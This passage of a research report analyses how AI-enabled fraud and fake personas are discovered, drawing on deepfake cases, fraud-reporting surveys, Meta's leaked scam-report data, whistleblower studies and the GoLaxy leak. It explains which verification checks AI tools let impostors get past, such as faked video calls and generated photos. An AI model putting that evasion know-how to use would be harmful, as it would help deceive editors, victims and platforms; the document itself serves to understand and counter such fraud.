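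Invented facts are also becoming easier for deceivers to avoid. Gravemont was a careless mistake, and an AI system that can search the web could have picked a real former mining town. Furedi's request for documents would still have been hard to satisfy, although a language model could forge a public-records request. Speaking to the people a writer claims to have interviewed is a stronger check. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, did this in 2025 when checking the work of the freelancer Victoria Goldiee, and several people said they had never spoken to her. Goldiee was willing to talk to him on the phone, so a call with her would have established only that somebody existed.

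Refusing a video call exposed Robson, but Arup's attackers had already faked one convincingly in 2024, and an operator with the same tools could now agree to the call. Editors who respond to these cases by requiring video calls may therefore be fooled in the same way as the Arup employee. The *Ottawa Citizen* now requires new opinion writers to meet a journalist in person and pose for a photograph, which is much harder to fake but excludes anyone who doesn't spend time in Ottawa.

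Editors also unconsciously treat a writer's effort as a sign that the writer is genuine, and AI makes that sign less reliable. *Wired* found Blanchard prompt and amicable during editing, and nearly a month of cooperative revisions reassured Perreaux about Robson. Answering detailed notes used to take a fraudster time and skill, but a language model can do it in seconds.

A missing history is harder to fake completely. AI makes it easy to create profiles, a personal website and a list of old articles, and once the first editor has accepted a piece, the trust cascade leads to genuine publications. Jones was suspicious because a reverse image search found no other copy of her photograph, but an operator could now generate many photographs of the same face. Generating images can't add a student to a university's register, so a missing student record is still a useful clue if somebody contacts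 the university.

Payment also causes problems for an invented person, because a bank account has to belong to a real one. This helped to expose Blanchard and the Mississippi columnist. But Taylor never asked for payment and the *Ottawa Citizen* didn't pay Robson, so the clue mostly helps to catch people who want a fee and is much less useful against political operations.

Better AI can't fully hide a suspicious request, because the operator eventually has to ask for what they want. AI can supply a more plausible reason for a secret transfer, but the operator still has to request the transfer. The fake Kuleba looked and sounded right, but his questions made Cardin suspicious. An operator can hide this clue by asking for very little, as the one behind Jones did by asking only to connect.

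Checking through a second channel is the method least weakened by better AI, provided the suspect didn't supply the channel. Calling a number from a suspicious email may only reach the same operator. Personal questions such as the one about Vigna's book are good improvised checks, but an operator who has broken into somebody's messages may know the answer. The AI imitation of a researcher that was built from ten years of private messages would have had many such answers. Calling the chief executive's usual number is therefore safer than asking a personal question, although a question is quicker when the suspect is already on the line.

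### The cases nobody heard about

Like other known cases, these eight can't show how often a clue exposes a fake. Many employees may have asked a personal question and got the right answer from a well-prepared impostor, and others may have hung up on a fake executive and told nobody.

These cases also cannot show how long fakes normally last, because the table covers only personas that were eventually exposed and omits any that are still writing columns. One longer-lasting case was the Iranian operation behind the invented journalists, which had been placing articles since July 2025 when OpenAI exposed it in October 2026. Tobitt lists no editor who had raised the alarm earlier. One Florida publisher had run a column without checking its author because it came from a small think tank that regularly supplied him with material.

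Half of the eight cases involve people who had professional contact with journalists or pitched articles to them, and journalists naturally take an interest in fake bylines. Invented job applicants, tenants or patients would probably get less attention. Hindsight may also have sharpened some memories of first doubts, such as Masri's impression of Taylor's face.

### Who caught the political deepfakes of 2024?

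Experts expected AI-made fakes to play a large part in the 2024 elections, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) finds no documented case in which a deepfake video decided the result of any of that year's main elections. Raza also concludes that journalists and ordinary users, not detection software, identified the overwhelming majority of the political deepfake videos that fact-checkers documented.

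This fits the eight cases, but the evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Raza's main text doesn't count the videos or say who identified each one. Only one of its three examples is a video from 2024. In it, the former Indonesian president Suharto appeared to address voters. Suharto died in 2008, so many viewers could recognise the fake without software or special skill. The second example is a 2023 audio recording from Slovakia, which fact-checkers flagged from its context. The third is the Biden robocall, for which Raza describes how investigators attributed the recording, but not who noticed that it was fake.

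Raza also cites two outside reports for the general claim. One is a Brennan Center report from April 2024, before four of the five elections Raza lists had finished.

The evidence is also skewed towards human finders, because fact-checkers publish what they debunk and platforms seldom announce what they block. Raza replies that platforms' transparency reports for 2024 don't describe large-scale use of detectors, and that there is no published record of fakes that software suppressed. These replies weaken the case that software blocks many fakes without the public knowing, but they can't rule it out. The public learned that Reddit's filters had hidden many of the Zurich team's accounts only because the researchers disclosed their experiment.

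Raza's finding is therefore plausible for videos that attracted public attention, but it is closer to an informed judgement than a measurement. It does not show how many fakes were stopped by software or how many were never identified.

The paper has firmer evidence on what researchers have studied, based on Raza's classification of 438 papers on deepfake detection published between 2017 and 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) concerned videos of public figures and 111 concerned audio, nearly all of it recorded in advance. None focused mainly on detecting fakes during a live conversation. The true number may not be zero, because Raza sorted the papers using keyword rules without a separate check by hand, and the collection underrepresents security conferences. Still, the gap is striking because the Arup employee, the Ferrari executive and Cardin all had to judge a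 live call without waiting for a fact-checker.

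## Surveys and complaint records: how many scam victims report, and what happens then

An executive or a senator who gets a fake call has an organisation to report it to, while a person who has sent $2,000 to a scammer posing as a grandson usually has to work out alone whether to report it, and to whom. Most of what we know about these victims comes from surveys and complaint records, which don't count the same people.

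In a victim survey, researchers question a sample of the whole population and scale up the answers. The resulting estimates include victims who never told any authority, whom complaint records leave out.

### The same frauds, counted twice

*Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), by the UK's Office for National Statistics, compares survey estimates of fraud with reported offences. The office used its Crime Survey to estimate that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, recorded 299,046 offences, about 7% as many.

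Victims give a somewhat higher figure, saying they reported one in eight frauds to the police or Action Fraud, according to *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*. Presumably some of those reports never became recorded offences. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* points out that Action Fraud also takes reports from businesses. The survey covers only households, so Action Fraud's count must include fewer than 7% of household frauds.

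Most of these frauds were unlike the one aimed at Ruth, though. More than half involved bank and credit accounts, for example payments with stolen card details, and the victim had no contact with the offender in 79% of all incidents. That leaves roughly 900,000 incidents in which there was contact. The one-in-eight rate may not hold for those, because their victims have more to be embarrassed about than people who find a strange payment on their statement.

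The latest survey, for the year to June 2026, puts the total at 4.5 million, up 11%. The ONS attributes the rise to bank and credit account fraud, so the increase is poor evidence that more people are falling for cloned voices. ONS interviewers visit people aged 16 and over in private households but not in care homes, where some of the people least able to check a suspicious call live.

Most officially recorded fraud consists of cases that banks and other companies noticed and chose to share. Besides the Action Fraud offences, the authorities received 381,709 reports from Cifas and 545,023 from UK Finance, two industry bodies that pass on frauds against their members. These reports make up about three-quarters of the total.

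### Whom victims tell

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses three surveys sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. They complained to the seller or manufacturer in 30% of cases, and to a bank, card company or other payment service in about 12%. In only 4.8% did they complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, one of the private organisations that handle consumer complaints in North America.

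Nearly half of fraud victims tell someone who might be able to do something about it. They most often tell the seller, who is often the fraudster. The usual claim that only one victim in twenty reports the fraud is true only of reports to official bodies. More than twice as many victims tell a bank as tell all the official bodies combined.

The rate also depends on the type of fraud. Of people billed for something they hadn't agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. People who get an unexplained bill know that something is wrong, but those whose computer seems to work after a bogus repair may not realize they were cheated. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to an official body, compared with fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product.

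These surveys rely on memory, and they mostly picked up small losses, with a median of $100 in 2017. Raval (2020), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, avoided the memory problem by using records of affected customers from nine companies that the FTC had taken action against. Raval then looked for complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's complaint database. In cases with an average loss below $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases where the average was above $1,000.

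| Source | Victims counted | Whom they told | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | US survey respondents, 2005 to 2017 | Anyone beyond family and friends | About 45% |
| Anderson | Same | A bank or other payment service | About 12% |
| Anderson | Same | A government agency or Better Business Bureau | 4.8% |
| Crime Survey | Households in England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Police or Action Fraud | About 12% |
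| Raval | Customers in cases with smaller average losses | The FTC or a body that shares complaints with it | 2.0% |
| Raval | Customers in cases with larger average losses | Same | 6.7% |

Even Raval's rates may be too high. The FTC uses complaints to choose which companies to pursue, so a company with hardly any complaints was less likely to become one of the nine cases. Having the customer lists doesn't remove this bias, which also affects published threat reports.

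None of these studies measured reporting of AI-enabled scams specifically. But they suggest that the 5% reporting rate in the simple model of discovery was about right for reports to official bodies and too low for reports to banks.

### From reported losses to real ones

The FTC uses Raval's rates to estimate how much fraud costs older Americans, by which it means people aged 60 and over. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) sets out the method, which is to divide the losses people reported by the share of losses that they are likely to have reported:

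estimated losses = reported losses ÷ reporting rate

If people who lost small amounts reported $20 million in losses and the reporting rate was 2%, they would have lost $1 billion in all. The calculation below estimates older adults' total losses for 2024 in the same way, in three brackets by size of loss. The second column shows older adults' reported losses, calculated by multiplying the reported losses of all age groups in each bracket by older adults' share, which was 22%, 28% and 43%.

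| Size of loss | Reported by older adults | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $34 million | ÷ 2.0% = $1.7 billion | ÷ 2.0% = $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | $221 million | ÷ 6.7% = $3.3 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $5.1 billion | ÷ 100% = $5.1 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $75.7 billion |
| Total | $5.3 billion | $10.1 billion | $80.7 billion |

The FTC's own range is $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, and the small difference at the top probably comes from rounding. The agency also publishes a much lower figure, $2.4 billion, for the losses older adults reported. That figure excludes complaints that give no age and data from the FBI's complaint centre. The calculation of the range includes some of the FBI data and assumes that people who left their age blank were about as old as those who gave it.

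Nearly all of the range comes from not knowing what share of people who lose $10,000 or more report it. The low estimate assumes that they all do, which can't be right. The high estimate assumes that they report no more often than people who lost a few thousand dollars, although none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss as large as $10,000. The total would be about $15 billion if half of those who lost $10,000 or more reported it, and about $30 billion if one in five did. Studying this group would improve the estimate far more than another survey of people who lost $100.

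Older Americans reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, 2026). The 6,769 people who reported losing $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the reported losses (Inland News Today, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*, 2026). The yearly reported total can therefore change a good deal if a few thousand people become more or less willing to report.

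### Counting scams that involved AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first included a section on AI in its annual report in 2026. It received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Complaints about all types of internet crime numbered over a million, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). AI was therefore involved in about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

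The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The mix of scams, rather than AI itself, probably explains much of the difference. Investment scams, which tend to involve large losses, account for $632 million of the $893 million lost in AI-related complaints, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. People who have lost a lot of money may also review what happened more carefully and be more likely to decide that AI was involved.

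The FBI warned that its figures for AI may be too low. A victim sees or hears only what the operator sends, and a message in good English may come from a language model, a fluent writer hired for the job or a copied script. Targets of the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned could not tell from reading its messages that ChatGPT had translated them. Cloned voices and faces give victims something to examine, but in the laboratory people miss many of them even when they know that some are fake.

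Victims can also make the opposite mistake and report AI when none was used. Listeners in the laboratory often mistook real voices for fakes, and a victim who has read about voice cloning may well mistake a good mimic for a clone. Nobody has checked a sample of the FBI's complaints against evidence from the operators, so it is unclear how far the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

Surveys have the same difficulty. Oluwasanya (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants*, asked 31 professionals, nearly all of them Nigerians living abroad, whether an AI-enabled scam had targeted them in the past year. Nearly a quarter said yes, and others weren't sure, which is probably the most accurate answer most people could give. The sample is tiny and came through the researcher's contacts, but a much larger one would not solve the problem, because respondents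 can't observe whether a scam used AI.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025. This is the FBI's figure of $893 million in reported losses multiplied by 7.1, the factor used for all under-reporting in the federation's *The Scam Economy*. This method assumes that victims report about 14% of their losses, whatever the size of the loss.

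Multiplying by 7.1 adjusts for victims who told nobody, but not for those who reported an ordinary scam because they didn't know AI was involved. If only half of the AI-related losses in the complaints were identified as such, the estimate should be $12.7 billion, and if only a tenth were, $63 billion. Losses wrongly attributed to AI would lower the estimate. The $6.3 billion is best read as an estimate of losses that victims believe involved AI.

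### Why people stay silent

People usually cite shame to explain why scam victims don't report. Fraud.org's *Top Ten Scams*, an analysis of 4,309 complaints from 2021, attributes this to embarrassment and the fear that friends and relatives will find out. This is plausible, but the complaints come from people who reported despite any embarrassment they felt, so they are weak evidence of why others didn't.

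The Crime Survey includes people who told nobody. Victims felt shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of incidents, and annoyance and anger were much more common. The 13% figure would probably be higher for scams in which somebody talked the victim into paying, since most frauds in the survey involve no such conversation. Even so, if victims kept quiet about seven frauds in eight and felt ashamed in about one in eight, shame can't explain most of the silence about fraud as a whole.

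Many victims have little to gain from reporting. In the Crime Survey, victims who lost money got all of it back in 70% of cases, and 70% had lost less than £250. Someone whose bank has already refunded £80 has no obvious reason to spend half an hour on a police form. The economists Grosz and Raval likewise argue that complaints in the US help the authorities and warn other consumers but may do little for the person who complains.

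People who need help may not expect to get any, sometimes with good reason. In Coast FM's *Why Britain's most common crime has been poorly investigated for decades*, an army veteran, Lance Bryant, describes losing £18,000 in a deal for a boat business that apparently didn't exist. Bryant claims the police said they couldn't help. When journalists asked about the case, the police couldn't find his report. We can't tell from anecdotes like this how often it happens, but each one gives future victims a reason not to report.

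Victims can also find it hard to know where to report a scam. An American who gets a call from someone posing as their bank could report it to the real bank, the phone company, the local police, the state attorney general, the FTC, the FBI or a Better Business Bureau. Even Keir Giles struggled to find anyone who would act on the Katie Jones profile, so Ruth had little reason to expect more help.

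The best evidence that inconvenience keeps some victims from reporting comes from a redesign of the FTC's reporting website. According to the FTC, Grosz and Raval found that making the site easier to use substantially increased the number of reports, and that reports from older adults rose the most. Because a simpler website doesn't make victims less ashamed or more hopeful of a refund, some of them had evidently been willing to report but had found it too much trouble.

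Age alone doesn't seem to stop victims from reporting. Anderson found no significant link between a victim's age and the likelihood of complaining, although better-educated victims complained more. Older Americans report fraud to the FTC at a higher rate than younger ones. About 74% of older Americans' reports in 2024 mentioned no financial loss, which means many came from targets who noticed the scam in time.

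### People who step in

Those no-loss reports show that targets often stop scams themselves, but someone else may have to intervene once a target has begun to believe the operator.

About 16% of the FTC's reports for people aged 80 and over came from someone acting for them, usually an adult child, a spouse or a carer, compared with 3.7% for people in their sixties. The median loss for the oldest group was $6,000 when somebody else reported, and $1,650 overall. Relatives may be more likely to find out about large losses, or may only report a loss when it is large. The reports show that relatives do discover scams, though often after the money has gone. A daughter who stops a payment in time, as Ruth's did, may not think to report it.

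Scammers try to keep their targets' relatives from getting involved. Older people who had dealt with scammers posing as FTC officials told the agency that threats of legal action had made them act before they could consult family or friends. The FTC now calls people who seem to be in the middle of such a scam, and its staff have to convince someone who has just spoken to an impostor that they really work for the agency.

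The FBI does something similar for cryptocurrency investment fraud. By the time of its 2025 report, Operation Level Up had warned more than 8,000 people, and the FBI credits it with reducing losses by over $500 million. Of the people contacted, 77% didn't know they were being scammed, according to Retirement Scam Guide's *The Scale of Elder Fraud in 2025*. Until the FBI contacted them, these people could not have appeared as victims in any survey or complaint record. The savings are harder to verify because they depend on a guess about how much more each person would have paid.

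Bank staff are well placed to step in because they see the payment before it leaves. Many American states let banks hold a transaction that looks like part of a scam. There is some evidence that training helps. Virginia Tech evaluated BankSafe, a course from AARP, the American organisation for older people. Bank and credit union staff who had taken the course reported four times as many suspected cases of financial exploitation as untrained staff and saved sixteen times as much money. A few very large payments can dominate the money figure, so it is less reliable than it looks. The course covers exploitation in general, including theft by relatives, so its effect on AI-enabled scams is unknown.

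Shop staff have a chance to stop a scam when somebody buys a stack of gift cards or sends a money transfer from the service desk. The FTC alleged that Walmart knew scammers were using its money transfers but kept processing them, and that it failed to train employees properly or warn customers adequately. Walmart paid $10 million to settle the case in 2025 and agreed to take effective steps against fraudulent transfers. The case doesn't show how many scams well-trained cashiers would stop.

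However good the voice clone is, the bank clerk or cashier still sees a customer doing something unusual with money. But the scammer can coach the customer to give a harmless explanation, and AI could make the coaching more convincing.

### Merchants who have learned to doubt photographs

Staff at a shop that refunds damaged goods see the same kind of deception again and again, so unlike Ruth, they have a chance to learn from it. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who handled complaints for online merchants and 13 who did so for platforms. One person had done both jobs.

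Chinese shopping platforms often refund customers without asking for the goods back, especially if the item was cheap or perishable. The customer sends a photograph of the damage, and software may approve the claim automatically if the price is low enough and the message contains certain keywords. Faking such a photograph used to take some skill or an item that was already damaged, but a fraudster can now photograph a good peach and have an image generator add mould.

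The merchants first looked for oddities in the pictures, and some ran the images through general-purpose AI tools. Both methods worked less well as image generators improved, so the merchants also started asking for more evidence, such as a video of the product from several angles. This makes a fake harder to produce because different views of the same crack have to match.

But customers often refused, and an honest customer with mouldy fruit might refuse too. Checking a claim could cost more than the product was worth. Perishable goods were especially hard to check, since a merchant who insisted on a return would learn little from the fruit's condition on arrival. If a merchant refused a refund, the dispute went to the platform, which tended to side with the customer. Merchants struggled to win without firm evidence that somebody had used AI to alter the picture.

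These merchants already suspected fraud and had a fair idea of what to look for, but proving it to a platform inclined to believe the customer would have cost more than it was worth. Small refunds can add up to a large fraud if an organised group files thousands of them, but each merchant sees only its own share. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a database of suspected fraud that platforms could share while protecting customers' privacy.

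The interviews can't show how common these frauds are. Merchants rarely learned for certain whether a picture was fake, so some of their stories may be about honest customers. The researchers also didn't test whether asking for videos catches more fraudsters than it deters customers with genuine claims.

### What happens to a report

When an American reports a scam to the FTC, the report goes into Consumer Sentinel, a database that investigators can search by company name, phone number or type of fraud. They use it to spot patterns and build cases, which sometimes lead to refunds. The FTC returned more than $311 million to consumers in the 2025 financial year, while consumers reported losing about $12.8 billion in 2024. Cases take years, so the two amounts don't cover the same frauds, but the comparison suggests that a typical victim recovers little.

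A report may also fail to reach the organisation that could use it. For an FTC advisory group, phone companies and banks discussed sharing data on scam texts, including those that customers had reported as junk. They met several times but could not agree on what, if anything, they could share about texts that impersonate banks, or on whether to share data routinely or only case by case. If a customer forwards a fake bank message to their phone company, the company can block the sender, but the bank, which might recognise the account receiving the money, may never see the message.

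The most detailed evidence on what a platform does with user reports comes from leaked internal Meta documents, which Reuters reported on in November 2025. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were submitting about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them. The company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Staff hoped to reduce that to 75%.

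Meta acted on about 4,000 valid reports a week and wanted to act on 25,000. Meta's own staff considered the rejected reports valid, so mistaken suspicions can't explain the rejections. Meta acted on 4% of valid reports, less than half the illustrative 10% in the model of discovery.

One of the documents, from December 2024, estimated that Meta's users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning adverts with clear signs of fraud. The company had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Meta charged likely scammers below that threshold higher prices for their adverts, which it described as a penalty to discourage them.

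A high threshold protects honest businesses from losing their accounts, but it also leaves many fraudulent ones in place. If the software's estimates were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers that it rated 90% likely to be fraudulent were frauds, and all of them could keep advertising. User reports could help most with these doubtful cases, since somebody who has paid for a product that never arrived has information that the software lacks.

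Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach to fraud. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

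Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scam adverts, because users had learned that Meta rejects their reports, or because the adverts had become more convincing. Meta's reply doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though regular random audits of its adverts could.

### Why removals don't measure what was missed

The EU's Digital Services Act normally requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to tell the user why, whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative, and whether it used automated tools. The European Commission collects these statements in a public database. In the great majority of them, the platform acted on its own initiative rather than on a notice.

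A notice in the legal sense is a report of illegal content, and platforms can record other kinds of notification separately. A user who presses an ordinary "report" button may therefore prompt a removal that is not counted under notices. The totals also mix scams with spam, counterfeit goods and much else.

Even with perfect categories, a high share of automated removals wouldn't show that a platform catches most scams. A platform that removes 9,900 scam accounts through its software and 100 after user reports can truthfully announce that it found 99% of the removed accounts itself. That percentage would be the same whether the platform missed 1,000 other scam accounts or 90,000, because it is calculated only from removed accounts.

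Rejecting valid reports actually improves the figure. Suppose that the software removes 9,000 scam accounts, and users send valid reports about 1,000 others.

| Valid reports the platform acts on | Accounts removed after reports | Automated share of removals | Reported scam accounts left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 90% | 0 |
| 25%, as Meta's staff hoped | 250 | 97.3% | 750 |
| 4%, as Meta's staff estimated | 40 | 99.6% | 960 |

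The platform in the bottom row appears to perform best but leaves the most scammers active. Its users also appear to find almost no scams, although they correctly identified all 1,000 accounts. Anyone using removal data to work out who discovers scams would conclude that software finds nearly all of them.

Better measures would include the share of valid user reports that a platform acts on, how long it takes to act, and how many scams remain in a random sample of what users see. Meta's staff had estimated the first and last of these, or something close to them. The public learned of the estimates only because somebody gave the documents to a journalist.

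## Insiders: what they reveal and which channels protect them

Meta's users could see that their own reports of scammers led to no action, but only people inside the company could see that it had ignored or rejected nearly all valid reports. Nobody has measured how often insiders are the first to expose AI-enabled deception, so the best available comparison is corporate fraud, for which researchers have measured this.

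### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with assets of at least $750 million. They started with shareholder lawsuits and dropped those that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. The remaining cases almost never ended with an admission of wrongdoing, so some may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

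The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify the first finder. A research assistant and at least one of the researchers coded each case separately, and the researchers coded all the cases again a year later. The first finder was sometimes not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower. They credited a newspaper only if its story didn't attribute the information to anyone else. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reasons to stay hidden, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against the company had been unusually high before the news broke.

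In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or board revealed the problem. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines.

| First finder | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
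| Media | 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Employees uncovered more cases than any other group, but still only about one in six. Their true share is probably higher, because an employee may have secretly tipped off the journalist or analyst who got the credit, and some companies may have confessed after a complaint from their own staff.

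Dyck and colleagues found that easy access to inside information made someone about 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposed a fraud. This advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to the biggest frauds, perhaps because outsiders find those worth the effort to investigate.

Money seems to encourage whistleblowing whatever the size of the fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This is most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 others (14%). Seventeen cases is a small sample, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for regulation and the industry's typical number of management layers. Whistleblowers in three settled cases received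 $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

More than a third of the employees who exposed fraud stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Journalists did much better. None of the 17 whose careers the researchers followed had moved to a worse job a year after breaking a story, compared with 12% of similar colleagues. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% when somebody else outside the company exposed it. An AI company's outside evaluators could face the same risk if the company chooses and pays them.

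Legal protection alone may not bring more employees forward. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection against dismissal and required listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. Employees' share of fraud exposures then fell from 18% to 13%, largely because auditors became far more active after the Act, which reduced everyone else's share. Among frauds that auditors did not expose, employees exposed 21 of 107 (20%) before the Act and 5 of 29 (17%) afterwards. With so few cases, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

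### When the employer wants to know

Employees are more prominent in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' (ACFE) *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. That means about 24% of all cases were discovered through an employee's tip and 9% through a customer's.

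Most of these cases involve people stealing from their employer, who wants to hear about it. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, the company itself had allegedly misled people, and the managers who would receive a complaint might be responsible. The ACFE figures are therefore more relevant to a bank whose clerk is helping a scammer than to a scam compound or an AI company hiding a danger.

Covert groups have insiders with excellent access, but little else that helps expose wrongdoing in ordinary companies. They have no auditors, analysts or shareholders to notice something odd in the accounts, and no employment tribunal will help a worker who informs on them. Many workers in scam compounds are also trafficking victims who can't leave, so they may face violence if caught informing.

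AI companies are closer to the firms in the fraud studies. But an accounting fraud eventually shows up in a company's finances, which many outsiders watch, while only a few dozen people may know the results of an unreleased model's safety tests. I expect insiders to account for a larger share of exposures at AI companies than in those studies, and more dangers to stay hidden if those people keep quiet.

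### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025, a trusted colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages in Mandarin. They appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state (The Record, *The GoLaxy papers*). In the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein recalls translating parts of them with a language model on his own machine because he didn't want another company to see them. His colleague Brett Benson, who reads Mandarin, at first wondered whether the file was a scam.

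An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions apparently leaked the GoLaxy documents, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" meant to follow public debate, build profiles of individuals and produce messages to influence them. GoLaxy claimed to have identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts while countering opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. In December 2023, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. It had also assembled profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress.

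A voter in Taiwan who argued with one of these personas could at best have noticed a strange account. The documents show who the clients were, which people the company was studying and what it wanted its accounts to do. Goldstein was struck by how often they mentioned the need for "resilient" personas that could spread messages without getting caught. Researchers knew who the operator was, unlike in the fox8 case, where they had found only the accounts, but Benson said it was still hard to catch a persona in use.

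GoLaxy called the claims about it misinformation, and denied building a bot network or working on Hong Kong or any election. But when the *Times* asked for comment, the company began removing references to its government work from its website. Former US officials said that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. The documents are therefore probably genuine, though some of their claims may be false.

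Some of the pages look like sales material, and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, warns in the same podcast that contractors brag. One firm working for the Russian government claimed that only 1% of its accounts were detected. Leaked records are one of the few places such a figure could appear, but a contractor has an obvious motive to understate its detection rate.

It is also unclear how much of this work AI did. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and the *Times* could not tell from them whether the system had generated and distributed propaganda automatically. Former officials said they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy campaigns in the United States. Vanderbilt has since published the archive as *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson), so others can check these readings. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance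 and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, has done its own analysis. German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how other for-profit firms help the Chinese Communist Party sway opinion abroad.

### A source inside a scam compound

In June 2025, WIRED reporter Andy Greenberg got an email from a man who said he was working inside a cryptocurrency romance scam in the Golden Triangle, where Laos, Myanmar and Thailand meet. The man, who called himself Red Bull, had already contacted many other news outlets, human rights groups and law enforcement, but only Greenberg replied, according to Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound*.

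Over the following months, Red Bull sent Greenberg scripts, training guides, photographs he had taken secretly, and enough information about his bosses for Greenberg to draw an organisation chart. He also recorded his screen for 100 minutes while scrolling through the compound's WhatsApp conversations. WIRED turned the recordings into about 4,000 pages of messages between the workers and their bosses. Red Bull eventually got out and returned to India.

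The whistleblower's real name is Mohammad Muzahir, according to Cybercrime Magazine's *Scam Compound Trafficking Victim To Cybercrime Whistleblower* (2026). He had gone to Laos for what he thought was an IT job. His bosses took his passport and made him work 15-hour shifts, using AI deepfakes to pose as wealthy women. Muzahir could see the script and his bosses' orders, and he knew the person typing was a prisoner, whereas a target would have seen a woman on a screen and a friendly chat.

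He also had far better evidence than any target, but got only one reply. Some of the people he wrote to may have thought he was a scammer, just as Benson half suspected that the GoLaxy file was a scam. An insider in a covert group usually can't prove who they are without putting themselves in danger.

Other workers have talked after leaving. Gressel and colleagues, who ran the week-long chat experiment, also interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them low-level workers and trafficking survivors. The insiders said that workers who win a target's trust hand the target to senior staff, who then take the money. A target may therefore send money on the advice of someone they have never talked to before. The researchers estimate that 87% of the labour goes into finding targets and gaining their trust, the part that language models could most easily take over. That estimate comes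 from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so other compounds may differ.

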